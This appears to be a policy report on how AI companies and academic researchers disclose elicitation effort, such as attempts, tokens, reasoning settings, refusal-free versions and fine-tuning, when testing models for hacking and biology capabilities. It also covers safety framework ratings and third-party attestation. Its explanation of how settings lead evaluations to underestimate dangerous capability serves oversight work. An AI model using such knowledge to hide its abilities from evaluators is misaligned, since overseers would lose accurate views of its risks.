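- Anthropic reported flexible token limits in hacking tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pass@5 scores on long virology tasks. Its staff had also studied failures and rewritten their prompts.
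- OpenAI reported pass@12 scores for GPT-5 on hacking challenges. It mentioned custom training, scaffolds and prompts, but did not specify which tests used them.
- Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in hacking tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 50 in tests of deception. In tests of AI research, it used either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours.

Google's figures for AI research are unusually helpful because they show that each of its two sets of runs totalled about 32 hours, divided differently.

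The institute found no mention of elicitation for the models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Those companies may have done some without describing it, so readers can't tell how much effort, if any, went into elicitation before a model received a low score.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) updates the comparison with evidence up to 3 June 2026 and adds the French company Mistral. By then Meta had described its scaffolds and tested a version of its Muse Spark model that lacked the usual refusals. It acknowledged that it had run sensitive biology tests without outside tools, which made the results lower bounds. The institute found no mention of dangerous capability evaluations for DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3.

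The table shows what the index records about tests of three leading models. A dash means the institute's summaries of the individual tests give no information, although the system card may. The evidence predates newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token limits | – | 50 million and 100 million, in UK AISI's tests | – |
| Attempts | 10 per challenge on one hacking test, 5 per browser flaw on another | 16 per hacking challenge and per simulated network | – |
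| Reasoning | Extended thinking on in most biology tests, off in hacking tests | – | Deep Think mode, with hacking tests run both with and without it |
| Versions that refuse less | In biology and AI research tests | Given to outside testers | – |
| Fine-tuning for a dangerous task | – | – | – |
| Staff hours | – | – | – |

An evaluator who wanted to match one of these budgets for a new model could copy the number of attempts for some tests, but would have to guess the expert time. The only token limits in the table come from a government institute, not from a developer's own tests.

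Even the number of attempts is easy to misread. OpenAI made 16 attempts at each hacking challenge and reported pass@12. If GPT-5.5 solved a challenge in one of its 16 attempts, that challenge would count as 75% solved under pass@12 but 6% under pass@1. The index describes Anthropic's score on the Cybench hacking tasks as pass@10 in one place and as pass@1 over ten trials in another. A model that solved every challenge in one of ten attempts would score 100% by the first measure and 10% by the second.

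The details companies disclose can reveal possible weaknesses in a test. Anthropic ran its hacking tests of Opus 4.7 with extended thinking off and effort at the default setting, though the agent had a separate tool for thinking between steps. Sun and colleagues found that models usually solve more tasks at higher effort settings, so Opus 4.7 might have done better with more effort. More effort couldn't have raised its score much on Cybench, where it scored 96%, but it could have made a larger difference on the harder task of writing working exploits for the Firefox browser.

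More reasoning does not always help. Google found that Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on hacking tests in Deep Think mode, which gives the model more time to reason, than without it. Google would have underestimated the model's hacking ability if it had tested only in Deep Think mode.

### What companies promise

System cards describe tests developers have already run, while safety frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out what developers promise to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) rated 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0% on a criterion if its framework didn't mention the subject and 100% if its commitment was exemplary. One researcher gave each initial score, and two others reviewed all the scores for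 consistency.

One criterion is whether a company justifies its elicitation methods as comprehensive enough to match the threat actors. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, and five companies 0%. Anthropic and Microsoft acknowledged the need to match realistic attackers and listed some methods, but gave no quantities. OpenAI earned its score by describing several elicitation strategies in detail, but its framework doesn't set a budget either. Even when a company scores well, outsiders may therefore not be able to work out how much effort it will put into elicitation.

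Budgets also need updating as elicitation gets cheaper, but few companies promise to track this. Ten of the 12 scored 10% or less on monitoring outside changes that affect risk, such as cheaper elicitation or more skilled threat actors.

These ratings measure written promises, which companies may break. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its evaluation results. The ratings can also go out of date. Anthropic's 75% is for its May 2025 policy, which the company has since rewritten.

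A former OpenAI employee makes a similar point about fine-tuning in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. OpenAI was the only company to promise tests of versions specially trained for a dangerous task, but its public reports did not make clear whether it was keeping the promise. The malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss is a clear example of such a test, though OpenAI planned to publish that model's weights.

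California's SB 53 may give companies a reason to keep their promises vague. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. If a company promised 1,000 hours of elicitation and spent 600, a regulator could prove that it had broken its promise. It would be much harder to show that a company had failed to make a "significant effort". The law also requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside involvement, but a summary could meet those requirements without mentioning hours or tokens.

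### Academic papers

University researchers also test AI models, and *Frontier Lag* audits how well they report the settings they use. The audit, first posted in May 2026 and revised in September, began with 112,303 records that matched keywords such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model". An AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the titles and abstracts and picked out 18,574 papers that tested named language models, mostly in applied fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. It then extracted details such as which model each paper tested and whether that model could use tools. Two people independently coded a sample to check DeepSeek's more subjective judgements.

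Among papers that tested models able to reason step by step, only 2.2% stated in the abstract whether reasoning was on. Abstracts are short, so full texts are a fairer test. The auditors could get the full text of 4,766 papers, about a quarter of the total.

| Detail reported in the full text | Share of relevant papers |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |
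| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.2% |

The share of papers that reported every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. None of the 705 education papers in this part of the audit did so. The settings don't include the hours researchers spent on elicitation, so even a paper that reported them all might not give another team enough information to match its effort.

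The audit includes a rough illustration of how much such omissions could matter. It starts with a score of 80.8% on a software benchmark and applies nine downgrades, such as a weaker scaffold and no tools, which together reduce the score to 9.9%. But the three downgrades with measured results also involve a switch to an older model, and the other six are estimates, so the illustration doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the settings alone.

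Few of these papers concern dangerous capabilities, so the audit doesn't show how safety evaluators behave. It still matters to policymakers who rely on published research to judge what AI can do. If a paper reports that a model failed but not whether the model could reason or use tools, it is weak evidence that an attacker using the same model would fail.

### Reasons to withhold details

Developers have two main reasons to keep elicitation details private. A description of the prompts, scaffold and training data that made a model better at biology could help someone misuse the model. The methods may also be commercially valuable, since a scaffold that makes a model better at hacking may also make it better at ordinary programming.

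The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop leading AI models, deals mainly with the security problem. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information into three tiers. Developers would publish general methods and main findings. They would share details of scaffolding and fine-tuning only with trusted groups, such as government agencies and other developers, and specific training data only with parties responsible for safeguarding the model.

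Many of the experts the Forum consulted thought developers should publish their elicitation techniques, but there was too little consensus for the Forum to recommend it. Some also wanted more openness whenever a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to examine the evidence. The Forum does suggest that developers could publish estimates of effort, such as hours spent, even if they keep their methods private.

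An attacker who learns that a team spent 1,920 hours and 50 million tokens per attempt without success gains very little, while another evaluator learns how much work it would take to match the test. Effort figures are more sensitive when elicitation succeeds. If a developer reported that its staff brought out a dangerous ability in 40 hours, an attacker would learn how little work it takes. The Forum advises developers to consider the results when they decide what to publish.

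When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, which would then state publicly that the elicitation was rigorous. Under STREAM, a developer that does this loses no credit for the omission. Reed and colleagues recommend the same arrangement when developers withhold details for commercial reasons.

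The value of an attestation depends on what the third party sees and is free to publish. METR's published review of the gpt-oss study was much more informative than a general assurance, even though OpenAI had to approve the summary and kept its danger thresholds private.

To let others check that budgets matched, a third party would have to confirm the hours, tokens, attempts and fine-tuning data that each model received, or at least that the amounts were equal. It could do this without revealing any prompts. An attestation that the developer followed best practice would not be enough.
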